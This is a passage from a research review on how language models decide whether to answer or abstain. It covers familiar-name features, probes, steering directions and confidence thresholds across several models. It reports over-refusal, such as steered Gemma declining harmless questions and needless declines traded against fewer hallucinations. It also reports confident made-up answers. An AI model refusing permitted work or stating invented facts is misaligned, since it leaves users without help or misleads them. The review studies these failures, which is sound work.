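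| Michael Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | lower known-answer features | sometimes a word such as "Underspecified" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | raise unknown-name features | does not decline |
| A paper by Josh Batson | declines | raise known-answer features | invents an answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | names a paper he didn't write | lower known-answer features | eventually declines |

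The researchers did not expect the result in the third row. If unfamiliar-name features promote declining, raising them should have made the model decline, but it didn't. Most of the other interventions worked as predicted, but only at strengths well above the features' natural activations. The graph therefore shows only part of how the model decides whether to answer.

The last row is the most useful for understanding confident mistakes. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field by other people. Several of the known-name and known-answer features from the Jordan question were active, though more weakly. They suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model then produced a plausible guess.

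### A famous person and an obscure fact

A name can be very familiar although the model doesn't know the particular fact in question. Suppose a model computes a push towards declining from the familiarity f of the name, on a scale from 0 to 1:

push = 3 − 5f

It declines if the push is above zero. The numbers here are invented.

| Question | Familiarity of the name | Push towards declining | Response | Chance that its answer would be right |
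|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie's country of birth | 0.95 | −1.75 | answers | 0.98 |
| First name of Marie Curie's maternal grandmother | 0.95 | −1.75 | answers | 0.05 |
| Birthplace of a minor poet | 0.30 | 1.50 | declines | 0.70 |
| Sport of an unknown person | 0.05 | 2.75 | declines | 0.05 |

The name Curie pushes the model equally toward answering both questions about her. Once the model is no longer declining the question about her grandmother, it has to say something, so it gives a name that fits, perhaps a common Polish one such as Maria. It states this name as plainly as it states Curie's country of birth. It also declines the question about the poet, which it would probably have got right. If the model instead declined whenever its chance of being right was below one half, it would decline the grandmother question and answer the one about the poet.

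A real model may do better than this because its features can respond to the whole question. The known-answer features in Claude were weaker for Karpathy's papers than for Jordan's sport. If the grandmother question lowered f to 0.55 in the example, the push would be 0.25 and the model would decline. The mechanism produces a confident error when a familiar name suppresses declining and the missing fact doesn't weaken the features enough to restore it.

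### Recognising a name without knowing the facts

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured familiarity and correctness on the same well-known, obscure and invented names in four sizes of Bielik, a family of Polish models. Before the model wrote anything, a simple measure of the concentration of its feed-forward activity separated well-known names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 at every size. But out of 42 famous athletes, the four models, from smallest to largest, described only 0, 2, 10 and 19 correctly in all five sampled answers.

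That grading was harsh because it could fail an answer for being cut off at the length limit. A more lenient standard gave 6, 16, 24 and 33. Even so, the smallest model recognised names almost perfectly while getting most of the facts wrong. Although the models contained information about whether a name was familiar, they declined only twice and hedged once in an audit of 2,520 answers about real and invented athletes.

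Errors about familiar names can also look like correct recall inside the model. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that strongly associates Barack Obama with Chicago. The association helps the model answer where he studied, but could also lead it to say he was born there.

To separate such errors from plain guesses, they blocked attention from the name to later tokens and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error associated, because it depended on what the model had learned about the name. They called the other errors unassociated.

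In Llama 3 8B, a probe on the last token's hidden state separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but the figure for associated errors was only 0.69. Answer probability scored 0.86 and 0.49, respectively. Some of this difference arises because associated errors are defined as those that behave like correct answers when attention is blocked. But even with 1,000 labelled examples of each kind, the probe separated associated errors from correct answers poorly.

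Cheang and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama to decline questions that had led to unassociated errors and to keep its correct answers. It then declined 82% of new questions of that type, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors. It also declined 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly, so the training did not teach it to tell associated errors from correct answers. Training on the associated errors themselves raised the rate for those questions only to 33%.

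Fame is only part of the explanation. Among the most viewed Wikipedia subjects in the data, 52% of Llama's answers were right, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. So even for popular subjects, most mistakes were unassociated errors, which a probe detects well.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports that, on questions with two scientists as candidate answers, every model setup made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. One GPT setup had an error rate of 8.2% in those cases and 13.5% in the rest. The paper attributes the errors to specific links, such as one between a person and an award or institution. This fits the Obama example, in which the problem comes from a strong link to the wrong city. The finding is about which answer a model picks, not whether it declines, so it doesn't count against a default to decline.

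Models may also contain some information about whether their answers are correct, beyond whether a name is familiar. After removing the questions that an earlier Gemma chat model declined, Ferrando and colleagues found a different feature whose activation separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. This feature was also active on ordinary text about undisclosed or unknown facts. The evidence is correlational, and the model had answered all the remaining questions anyway.

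### Does every model decline by default?

Later experiments confirm that familiarity can control abstention, but they don't confirm that all models decline by default. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) steered Gemma-4-12B along the mean difference between its activations for known and unfamiliar athletes. Steering towards unfamiliarity raised the rate of declining on 42 well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering towards familiarity on obscure and invented athletes lowered the rate from 73% to zero, and the model made up fluent biographies instead.

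These pushes were much smaller than those in Gemma 2. By the paper's formula, they were about 39% of the hidden state's length for the first result and 13% for the second. However, they acted at every token, including those of the answer as the model wrote it, and the direction came from the same athletes that the test used. The controls were also weak, because pushes of the same size in random directions never produced a decline but garbled every answer.

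In a broader comparison of four models, only Gemma-4-12B ever declined to answer. The other three, from the Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 families, gave 1,600 answers each (five to each of 320 questions) without declining, although a probe could separate real names from invented ones in all three. Gemma declined in 52% to 64% of its answers about real people, depending on their profession, but in only 3% of those about cities. Brzezinka interprets this as a policy of caution about biographies, added to the familiarity signal. Whether a model acts on familiarity therefore seems to depend on its training.

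Small models may decline for other reasons. All 147 declines that Kazei recorded in Qwen3-1.7B were on questions about events after its knowledge cutoff. Pushing the model towards declining often changed only its opening words.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, report nearly the opposite of a default to decline. They gave ten open models questions that had no definite answer or lacked necessary information. Just before the first word of each reply, they compared the model's highest score for a token that opens an answer with its highest score for a token that opens a decline. The answer token scored higher on 27% of the unanswerable questions. Contributions from the layers in the first 80% of the network favoured answering, even when the model went on to decline. Later layers pushed towards declining, but often too weakly to outweigh the earlier ones.

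The researchers then amplified the components they had labelled as promoting abstention, by up to three times. This lowered the rate of unsupported answers from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the rate of needless declines from 32.0% to 41.5%.

Nguyen and colleagues label a component as promoting an answer if it favours answering more on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. Such a component can still push towards declining when a question has no answer, so removing it can lead the model to answer. When they removed these components, the models switched from declining to answering more often than the reverse (31.7% against 3.4%).

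The disagreement with the work on Claude may come from differences in the models or in the questions. Unanswerable questions often contain familiar names, which would suppress declining in Claude too. Neither project tested the other's type of question, and Nguyen and colleagues explicitly exclude wrong answers to answerable questions.

The steering results in the Gemma models also do not show whether a model's ordinary response to a name determines whether it declines to answer. Brzezinka acknowledges this about the Gemma-4-12B result and suggests two ways to find out. One is to intervene only at the end of the prompt, on names that were not used to find the direction. The other is to look for evidence that a name affects declining through the familiarity signal.

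The deletion test in Gemma 2 comes closer, because the model declined much less often after the unknown-name direction was removed. But the deletion stopped every layer from writing along that direction at every token, so it could have disrupted more than name recognition. A more selective test would keep the feature within its natural range by giving it, for a familiar name, the value it normally has for an unfamiliar one, or the reverse. Familiarity may also affect the decision through many features that each contribute a little, so researchers would need to test groups of features as well as single ones.

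## Whether steering toward refusal uses knowledge of ignorance or only changes the opening words

Steering could make a model decline in at least two ways. It could raise an internal estimate that the model lacks the answer, so that the model declines for the reason it normally would. Or it could make a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff" the most likely opening, and the model would then complete the refusal as it would continue any other text. The steering experiments on familiar names mostly counted how often models declined, and that count would rise in both cases. Two studies from November 2026 come closer to distinguishing these possibilities.

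### Old facts that the model gets wrong

Kazei wrote 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema: 143 about well-known facts, 153 about obscure facts, and 488 about events after the training cutoff. The obscure facts are included because, with only easy old questions and impossible new ones, nearly all the wrong answers would be about recent events, and a probe could find them by detecting a recent year. One obscure question is who won Best Actor at the 1968 Academy Awards ceremony. The answer, Rod Steiger, was probably in the training data, but Qwen3-1.7B confidently names another actor.

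Qwen got 235 questions right and 402 wrong. The other 147 were the refusals mentioned earlier, all about events after the cutoff. Qwen declined none of the 153 obscure questions, even though it got 102 of them wrong, which suggests that missing knowledge alone is not enough to make it decline. A recent date is not enough either, since Qwen declined only 37% of the post-cutoff questions it did not answer correctly.

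The study's most successful probe on Qwen predicts whether the model will decline or give a wrong answer. To check that the probe wasn't just picking up features of the question, Kazei trained four classifiers without access to the hidden states. One used the words of the question, and another used simple measurements, such as the question's length and any year it mentioned. The third added the subject area, and the fourth also added a label for expected difficulty. The probe had to outperform the best of the four.

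| Model | Declined, out of failed post-cutoff questions | Best text classifier | Probe | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.4% | 82.0% | 89.4% | +7.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.2% | 67.6% | 83.9% | +16.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5% | 93.6% | 95.8% | +2.2 |

The Llama margin is within the noise, which isn't surprising because the model declines almost every question in the relevant group. The Qwen margin, the probe's lead over the word-based classifier, was 7.7 points when Qwen graded its own answers and 3.9 points when a Gemini model with web search regraded them.

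A positive margin shows that the hidden state contains information about the coming refusal that these classifiers could not get from the question, but it doesn't show that this information is an assessment of ignorance. The Qwen probe works best on the last layer, whose state the output layer turns directly into scores for the first word. When Kazei passed the probe's direction through the output layer, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of "as", the word that opens nearly all of Qwen's refusals. The probe therefore seems to detect mainly that the model is about to say "As". The correctness probe's overall lead over the text classifiers was within the noise, and on the obscure questions the probe did 2.5 points worse than the best of them.

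### Pushing the model and forcing its first word

In the steering test, Kazei added a multiple of the probe's direction once to the hidden state at the last prompt token, before Qwen generated any text. Each group had 30 questions. The size of each push below is a fraction of the hidden state's usual length.

| Without a push | Outcome measured | Pushed away from declining (1.2×) | No push | Pushed towards declining (0.9×) |
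|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | opens like a refusal | 0% | 10% | 97% |
| Wrong answer | whole reply is a refusal | 10% | 0% | 30% |
| Refusal | whole reply is a refusal | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| Refusal | gives a wrong answer | 77% | 0% | 0% |
| Right answer | still right | 93% | 100% | 57% |

Steering toward refusal made almost every wrong answer begin like a refusal, but only three in ten became refusals. For example, when asked who directed the film *Emilia Pérez* (Jacques Audiard), the model answered Luis Llosa without steering. With steering, its answer began "As of 2024" but gave another wrong name, Miguel Ángel Martínez. Steering away from refusal turned most refusals into wrong answers, so the refusals had not been withholding many correct ones. Nearly all right answers stayed right.

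Kazei then forced the reply to begin with "As" without changing the hidden state. This turned 37% of the same 30 wrong answers into refusals, and forcing "No" instead turned 27% into refusals. With so few questions, these rates are indistinguishable from the 30% that pushing the hidden state produced.

The experiment's design nearly guarantees this match, which makes it less informative than it looks. Kazei applied the push after Qwen's last layer, where no later layer or token can use the changed state, so the push can affect the reply only through the choice of first word. It therefore could not have damaged or revealed any stored fact. Kazei also had the model always take the most probable token, so once the push has produced "As", the model writes whatever it would have written after a forced "As". The experiment shows how often that opening leads to a refusal, which in Qwen is about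 a third of the time for questions it would otherwise get wrong. It can't show whether an estimate of ignorance in an earlier layer normally leads the model to choose that opening.

Two other directions had the same effect. One came from a sparse autoencoder feature associated with the word "as", and the other from directly optimising a vector to make refusal openings more likely. The three directions are 50 to 81 degrees apart (unrelated directions would be 90 degrees apart). On 201 wrong answers, pushing the state by 0.3 times its length produced a refusal opening 35% of the time along the probe's direction, 91% along the "as" feature and 100% along the optimised vector. Pushing along the probe's direction also raised a feature associated with hedging, which is normally active on 82% of refusals and 12% of wrong answers. Pushing hard along the "as" feature turned off the hedging feature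 but produced refusals at about the same rate, so Qwen could refuse without the hedging feature.

Random directions of the same length were much weaker, turning at most 13% of wrong answers into refusals at pushes up to 0.9 times the state's length. The effect therefore depends on the direction, but the common feature of the stronger directions is that they raise the score of a refusal opening.

The Gemma 2 2B test is better in this respect because the push came at layer 19, so later layers could respond to it. Pushes of 0.31 and 0.92 times the state's length turned 30% and 40% of wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3% to 20% for two random directions. Kazei reports no forced-opening control for Gemma, so we can't tell how much of this effect came from changing the first word. The Llama 3.2 3B test had only 12 wrong answers. Pushing in either direction by about eight times the state's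 length raised refusals, to 75% and 83%, so these pushes seem to have disrupted the model.

The most direct test of whether information about correctness makes a model decline was to push Qwen along its layer-18 correctness direction, and it found no evidence that it does. Refusal rates ranged from 0% to 17%, with no relation to the size of the push. But Qwen's correctness probe had hardly any information beyond the question's text, so the direction may have carried little information about correctness. The direction also came from a probe, which can be a poor choice for steering. Llama would be the most interesting model to test again, because its probes had more information beyond the text. On two standard sets of trivia questions, its refusal probe scored 18 and 25 points higher than the text classifiers. A separate correctness probe scored 21 and 18 points higher than them on the questions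 that Llama attempted.

### Why a good probe can be a poor steering direction

Sadeghi and Becker compared probing and steering along a continuous family of directions in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B. The family is

w(λ) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ, rescaled to length 1

Δμ is the difference between the two groups' means, for example those of true and false answers. Σ is the covariance within the groups, which measures how widely their members spread in each direction, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the formula shrinks the parts of Δμ that lie in directions where the groups spread widely. When λ is very large, Σ has little effect and w(λ) points along Δμ.

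Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers. The averages of the two groups differ by 4 in the first number and by 1 in the second, so the mean difference is (4, 1). Within each group, the first number has a standard deviation of 4 and the second has one of 0.5. Setting λ to zero divides each difference by its variance:

(4/16, 1/0.25) = (0.25, 4)

This direction relies mostly on the second number, where the groups' averages are closer together but the groups overlap less. If the numbers vary independently and follow bell curves, its AUROC is 0.94, against 0.77 for the mean difference. But a push along it moves the hidden state only 30% as far along the mean difference, (4, 1), as an equally long push along the mean difference itself. If the model's behaviour depends on movement along the mean difference, this direction steers the model more weakly even though it is the better probe.

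Stronger steering disrupts a model more, so Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at strengths that changed the model's next-word predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. The best probes, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, used λ between one and three times the average variance within the groups. Steering worked best with λ between 10 and 316 times that variance, which put the direction closer to the mean difference. This pattern held for both truthfulness and sentiment in all three models, and in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

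For truthfulness, a direction near the best probe changed the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, but the probe used whole reviews while the steering used short prompts. When both used the same short text, the direction with λ equal to the average variance steered only 22% to 54% as strongly as the mean difference.

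Gemma shows the opposite mismatch most clearly. Its mean-difference direction for truthfulness was a weak probe, with an AUROC of only 0.60, but steering with it still changed the model's answers. So when steering with a probe's direction has no effect, as with correctness in Qwen3-1.7B, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information.

### Uncertain errors give way first

The same study then steered the models towards "unknown" on 4,000 questions from PopQA, which covers people, films, books and places of varying fame. The prompt allowed "I don't know" and included it as the answer to a question about an invented person. Sadeghi and Becker again sorted errors by how often the model repeated its wrong answer, comparing uncertain errors, which it rarely repeats, with confident errors, which it nearly always repeats. They applied the steering at a layer a little before the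 middle of the network, starting at the last token of the prompt and continuing while the model answered.

| Rise in abstention (percentage points) | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| Confident errors | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Right answers | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Uncertain errors, random direction | 7 | 9 | 1 |

Like the "unknown" direction, random directions turned uncertain errors into abstentions more often than confident ones, and did so at every strength tested. A random direction has no connection with ignorance, so this ordering cannot show that the "unknown" direction has one. The first two rows therefore cannot establish that steering works together with an internal assessment, so that the model declines when it is already uncertain and still answers when it is confident.

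A simpler explanation is that some answers outscore "I don't know" by less than others. Suppose the model's best answer outscores "I don't know" by 1 when it is an uncertain error, and by 5 when it is a confident error or a right answer. Steering that adds 2 to the score of "I don't know" replaces only the uncertain error with "I don't know", while steering that adds 6 replaces all three answers. The amount added is the same for every question, so it carries no information about any of them.

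The results at higher steering strengths fit this account, because confident errors began to turn into abstentions only when right answers did too. At the strongest setting in Llama, abstention rose by 40 points on confident errors and 33 points on right answers. The spread of probabilities for the first word of the answer also distinguished uncertain from confident errors better than the probe did, with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.87 against 0.59 to 0.71. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Bigelow and colleagues found a similar pattern within written reasoning: models were easier to steer at tokens where they were more uncertain. Their explanation is that steering works best before a model has committed to an answer.

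The random control accounts for at most part of the increase in abstention. When both directions disturbed neutral text equally, the "unknown" direction produced 37, 21 and 17 points more abstention on uncertain errors than a random one. The "unknown" direction must therefore promote abstention specifically, though it could do so by raising the score of "I don't know".

The way Sadeghi and Becker built the direction makes this quite likely. They took the average hidden state for questions on which none of six answers was right, and subtracted the average for the others. But abstentions made up 68% to 92% of the first group, so the direction mostly separates questions the model is about to decline from questions it can answer. They acknowledge this but did not try a direction based on wrong answers alone.

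### Letting the probe choose when to push

In a further test, Sadeghi and Becker steered the model toward abstaining only on questions a probe flagged as likely to have no right answer among the six. They set the threshold so that the probe would flag about a tenth of the questions the model answered correctly. They decided in advance to count this gating as a success if it kept at least 80% of the extra abstention on uncertain errors and at least halved the needless abstentions on right answers.

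Only Qwen passed, where gating kept 84% of the benefit and cut the number of right answers lost to 29% of the ungated figure. In Llama, gating cut that number to a third but kept only 65% of the benefit. In Gemma, gating kept 95% of the benefit, but there were few losses to prevent, since ungated steering had lost only five right answers out of 644 and gated steering lost four.

A gate based on the spread of first-word probabilities passed in Llama and failed in Qwen and Gemma, so the hidden-state probe was not clearly the better choice. Probe-gated steering did beat weaker steering applied to every question. For the same loss of right answers, it raised abstention on uncertain errors by 29 points in Llama, compared with 25 without the gate. The gains were 25 and 12 points in Qwen, and 17 and 15 in Gemma.

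This is useful for making a model decline more selectively, but the selectivity comes from outside the model, because the researchers used the probe's score to decide when to intervene.

### An assessment, a decision or a phrase

A steering direction could also represent a general decision to decline, whatever the reason, rather than an assessment of ignorance or a form of words. Strengthening it would then change more than the first word, but would not give the model information that it lacks a fact.

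Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found signs of such a shared decision. They built 213 sets of four closely matched requests. In each set, one request concerned something that doesn't exist or that the model couldn't know, one was harmful or invaded someone's privacy, and the model should answer the other two. In six models, they computed one mean difference for refusals due to missing knowledge and another for safety refusals. At the layer where the two were most alike, their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79, so they shared a large component.

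A probe trained only on safety refusals also classified 80% to 86% of the knowledge cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe trained on knowledge refusals classified only 58% to 63% of the safety cases correctly. Adding either the safety or the knowledge mean difference made the models decline more harmless requests, with a smaller effect in Gemma than in Llama. Adding the part specific to missing knowledge shifted the models' stated reasons toward missing information. Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then produces the reason in its last layers.

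The model may assess the request earlier than that conclusion implies, and the late layers may only put the reason into words. At the layer where the two mean differences were most alike, a quarter to half way through the network, a probe separated unanswerable from answerable requests with about 95% accuracy. The researchers also kept only the sets on which all six models declined and answered as intended, and many of the unanswerable requests concerned invented things. Uncertainty about an ordinary fact that a model has only partly learned could work differently.

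Steering can also produce other kinds of refusal without a sensible reason. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), the researchers raised groups of features in Gemma-2-9B-IT on harmless questions. When they raised features linked to safety refusals, the model declined to explain how to learn Spanish, saying that learning a language was "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor". When they raised features linked to questions about the model itself, it refused by saying that as a language model it couldn't personally learn. Only 14% to 16% of the harmless questions led to refusals, but the style of refusal depended on which features the researchers raised.

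Quite different directions can also have the same effect. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for eleven kinds of refusal, but steering along them led to much the same trade-off between proper refusals and needless ones. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that several directions control safety refusals about equally well, but that even five directions together don't reliably control refusals in other contexts. The second result is a reason not to treat any single vector as the model's signal for "I don't know".

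Some evidence suggests that steering can do more than change the opening words. *U-Space* (2026) identifies directions for several kinds of uncertainty, including ambiguity and incomplete information. Steering along the ambiguity direction midway through a model's reasoning made it lose confidence in the passage the researchers had targeted. Steering that only produced the opening of a refusal could not have this effect, but steering that promoted doubtful wording in general might.

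For Qwen3-1.7B, the evidence favours the explanation that steering only changes the opening words. The model's refusals depend heavily on those words, never occur on obscure older facts, and aren't reliably produced by steering along the correctness direction. For the larger models on PopQA, a general push towards abstention is enough to explain the results, but the experiments do not rule out that the models are assessing their own ignorance.

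Even then, uncertainty could affect whether a model declines. If four names have similar scores, each may score lower than a single firm answer would, so a lower score is enough for "I don't know" to be chosen. The model would decline more often when it was unsure, although no part of it had assessed whether it knew the answer. The internal uncertainty signal would be the closeness of the competing scores, and a probe trained to find a separate "ignorance" direction would target the wrong signal.

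### How to tell them apart

A better experiment would compute a direction from right and wrong answers alone, leaving out questions the model declines. The researchers would then choose pairs of questions on which the best answer beats "I don't know" by the same margin, but the model has learned only one of the two facts. At a middle layer, they would take the value along this direction from the question about the unlearned fact and substitute it into the other question, as in the test suggested for familiar names. Without matched margins, uncertain answers could change to "I don't know" just because they were already close to doing so.

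The next step would be to fix the opening of the reply at "The answer is" and let the model choose between answer letters and a letter for passing. In other runs, the researchers would ask for a confidence rating, or give the model harmless requests that need no particular fact, such as writing a short poem. The three accounts predict different results:

| Test | Estimate of ignorance | General decision to decline | Opening words only |
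|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed opening, with a letter for passing | passes more often | passes more often | no change |
| Confidence rating | falls | little change | no change |
| Request for a poem | no change | declines more often | declines more often |

The comparison would need many random directions, since a single one can be unusually weak or strong. It would also need a vector optimised only to promote refusal openings, like Kazei's, scaled to produce as many refusals in ordinary conversation as the tested direction. If the two vectors had the same effect on passing and on confidence ratings, there would be no reason to think the tested direction carried an assessment of ignorance. If only the tested direction changed passing and confidence ratings, without affecting the poem, the model would probably be using information about what it doesn't know.

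## Steering confidence to change how often a model abstains

In a free-form reply, it is hard to tell whether a model declines because it lacks the answer or because its reply began with the words of a refusal. Multiple-choice questions avoid most of this problem because answering and abstaining each take a single token. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* uses such questions to argue that models abstain when their internal confidence falls below a threshold. The paper is by a Google DeepMind team that overlaps with the one behind the confidence-rating experiments.

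The study has four phases. Models answer with no way to abstain, then with an abstain option, then under steering, and finally under instructions that set the threshold.

### Questions with and without an abstain option

The team first had each model answer 1,000 factual questions with four options each. For example, one question was who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the options were the right answer (Sugeno), a similar wrong answer (Kazuo Tanaka), a dissimilar one (Linus Pauling) and an unrelated one (Golden Gate). The team measured confidence as the probability the model gave to its chosen answer. They left out an abstain option at this stage because it would have taken probability away from the answers.

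The raw probabilities were much too high, so the team rescaled them using another 1,000 questions. They divided each model's scores for the options by a constant before converting them into probabilities. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best constant was 4.1. If there were only two options and one scored 4.1 higher than the other, its raw probability would be 98% and its rescaled probability 73%. GPT-4o's rescaled confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.75.

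The model then received the same questions with a fifth choice added. The prompt included a warning that "some questions may have NO correct answer among the options" and an instruction to choose 5 if no answer was clearly correct. Every question actually had a correct option.

GPT-4o chose 5, declining to answer, on 56.6% of the questions. It got 69.1% of the rest right, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything, which is a small gain for declining more than half the questions. If its accuracy would still have been 63.7% had it answered them all, it would have got about 60% of the declined questions right.

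### A curve linking confidence to abstention

To relate abstention to confidence, the team fitted a logistic curve:

Pr(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β₁C), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

C is the confidence from the test with no abstain option, on a scale from 0 to 1. For GPT-4o, the slope β₁ was −4.87, and the paper puts the point of even odds near 77% confidence. Combining the two gives

Pr(abstain) ≈ σ(4.87 × (0.77 − C))

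As confidence rises from 60% to 90%, the expression in brackets falls from 0.83 to −0.63, and the chance of abstaining falls from about 70% to about 35%.

These figures are rough because the slope comes from a fit that uses confidence alone, while the paper attributes the 77% even-odds point to a fit that also includes question difficulty. The confidence-only fit has an even-odds point near 56%, which would make the chance of abstaining 46% at 60% confidence and 16% at 90%. So it isn't clear how often GPT-4o abstains at a given level of confidence. The slope is more dependable because it changes only to −5.26 when the fit includes all the predictors. In both calculations, the odds of abstaining fall by a factor of 4.3 between 60% and 90% confidence.

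The other predictors were difficulty (how often GPT-4o got the question right over 20 runs), how closely Wikipedia text matched the question, and measures of the question's topic and wording. On a common scale, confidence had about ten times the effect of any other predictor.

Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B showed similar slopes, but their even-odds points ranged from 38% confidence for Gemma to 74% for DeepSeek. Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4% of questions, so the team left it out of the analysis.

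Confidence still left most of the variation in abstention unexplained. For GPT-4o, the fit using confidence alone had a pseudo-R² of 0.106, on a scale where 0 is no better than always predicting the average rate and 1 is perfect. The team measured confidence here without changing it, so the link is a correlation.

### Building the vector and pushing Gemma along it

Steering requires access to a model's hidden states, so the team used Gemma 3 27B. They recorded its hidden states at the last token of the prompt with the abstain option, just before the answer. For each question that Gemma answered correctly, they computed a margin:

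m = highest probability among options 1 to 4 − probability of option 5

They picked 25 of the 75 questions with the highest margins and 25 of the 75 with the lowest, so that the chosen answer numbers were about equally common in both groups. The steering vector was the high-margin mean minus the low-margin mean.

| Average probability | High-margin group | Low-margin group |
|---|---|---|
| Best answer | 0.64 | 0.29 |
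| Abstain option | 0.12 | 0.27 |

The team scaled the vector to 3% of the hidden state's length, multiplied it by factors from 0.5 to 2, and added or subtracted the result at one layer at a time. The largest change was therefore 6% of the hidden state's length, a much weaker intervention than those in the experiments on familiar names.

On 500 other questions, Gemma abstained 28.2% of the time without steering. The strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%, averaged over layers 30 to 40. Accuracy on the answered questions was 59.2% with the strongest low-confidence push and 53.7% with the strongest high-confidence push.

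Multiplying accuracy by the share of questions answered shows what the extra answers were worth:

| Share of all questions | Strongest push to low confidence | Strongest push to high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 66.5% | 7.0% |
| Right answer | 19.8% | 49.9% |
| Wrong answer | 13.7% | 43.1% |

From one end of the steering range to the other, the share of questions Gemma answered rose by 59.5 percentage points, and the share it got right rose by 30.1 points. If steering didn't change which answer it preferred, Gemma got about half of the extra questions right, compared with 59% of those it answered even when pushed towards low confidence. Guessing would give 25%. Steering therefore changed how often Gemma answered, but which questions it chose to answer was only weakly related to whether it would be right.

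### How much of the effect passed through confidence

The steering could have lowered Gemma's confidence or made Gemma more cautious at the same level of confidence. The team tried to distinguish these possibilities with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through intermediate variables.

One intermediate variable was the net confidence shift, which is the change in the highest answer probability minus the change in the abstain probability. The other was the policy shift, which is the change in the expected abstention rate at a fixed answer probability. For example, if a model without steering abstained on 40% of questions where its best answer had a probability of 0.4, and steering raised the abstention rate on such questions to 50%, the policy shift would be 0.10.

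Each unit of steering strength raised the net confidence shift by 0.11, and each unit of that shift changed the log-odds of abstaining by −5.15. Steering's effect through confidence was therefore about −0.55 per unit. Its total effect was −0.82 per unit, so the paper attributes 67.1% of the total to confidence and, by the same method, 26.2% to policy. The remaining direct effect was −0.32, or 39% of the total. These percentages aren't shares of a whole, and they sum to more than 100 because effects on log-odds aren't strictly additive.

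The team repeated the analysis with question difficulty included, in case steering had more effect on easy questions and the model also abstained less often on them. With difficulty included, the figure for confidence was 71.0%.

### Telling the model what threshold to use

In the last phase, the team told the models to silently estimate the probability, from 0 to 100, that their answer was right. The models were to give that answer if the estimate exceeded a threshold T, and otherwise to choose option 5, which now meant asking an all-knowing model for help. The team varied T from 0 to 100 in steps of 10.

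Leaving difficulty aside, the fitted curve has the form

Pr(abstain) = σ((T − T\*) / τ), with T\* = shift + scale × C

C and T are both percentages. T\* is the threshold at which the model is equally likely to answer or abstain, and τ sets how gradual the switch between the two is. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have a scale of 1 and a shift of 0, so at 80% confidence it would switch at a threshold of 80%.

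| Model | Abstention without a set threshold | Scale | Shift | T\* at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 1.80 | −97.6 | 46% |
| Qwen 80B | 43.8% | 1.49 | −52.3 | 67% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82.0% | 1.05 | −8.5 | 76% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2% | 0.66 | +1.0 | 54% |

A scale of 1.80 means that one extra point of confidence offsets 1.8 points of threshold. GPT-4o was also very cautious. When T is zero, the instruction gives it no reason to abstain, but with τ at 31, the fitted curve puts its abstention rate at about 42% when its confidence is 60%.

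The values of T\* in the table leave out the difficulty term, which makes DeepSeek look almost ideal. Including the term at the average difficulty raises DeepSeek's T\* from 76% to about 96%, so the model would often answer when its confidence was well below the threshold.

With the original prompt wording, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The team had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. Choosing the prompt this way favours sensitivity to the threshold, which may be one reason for Gemma's low scale. Adding confidence to a fit that already included the threshold improved the fit least for Gemma, the only model the team steered. Its pseudo-R² rose from 0.342 to 0.368, compared with a rise from 0.105 to 0.241 for GPT-4o.

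Because the team set the thresholds themselves, this phase shows that instructions can cause a model to abstain more or less often. It doesn't show that changes in confidence can do so, because the team again only observed confidence. They measured it in separate runs without any threshold, where the instructions could not have changed it, so these measurements don't support their conclusion that the instructions left the underlying confidence "fundamentally unchanged".

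Models may also find a stated threshold easier to follow than a penalty for mistakes. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses λ points and abstaining scores zero. Answering has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds λ / (1 + λ), which is 80% when λ is 4. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models kept answering as the penalty rose, and their average scores on hard questions fell below zero. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

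### How much of the steering result is built in

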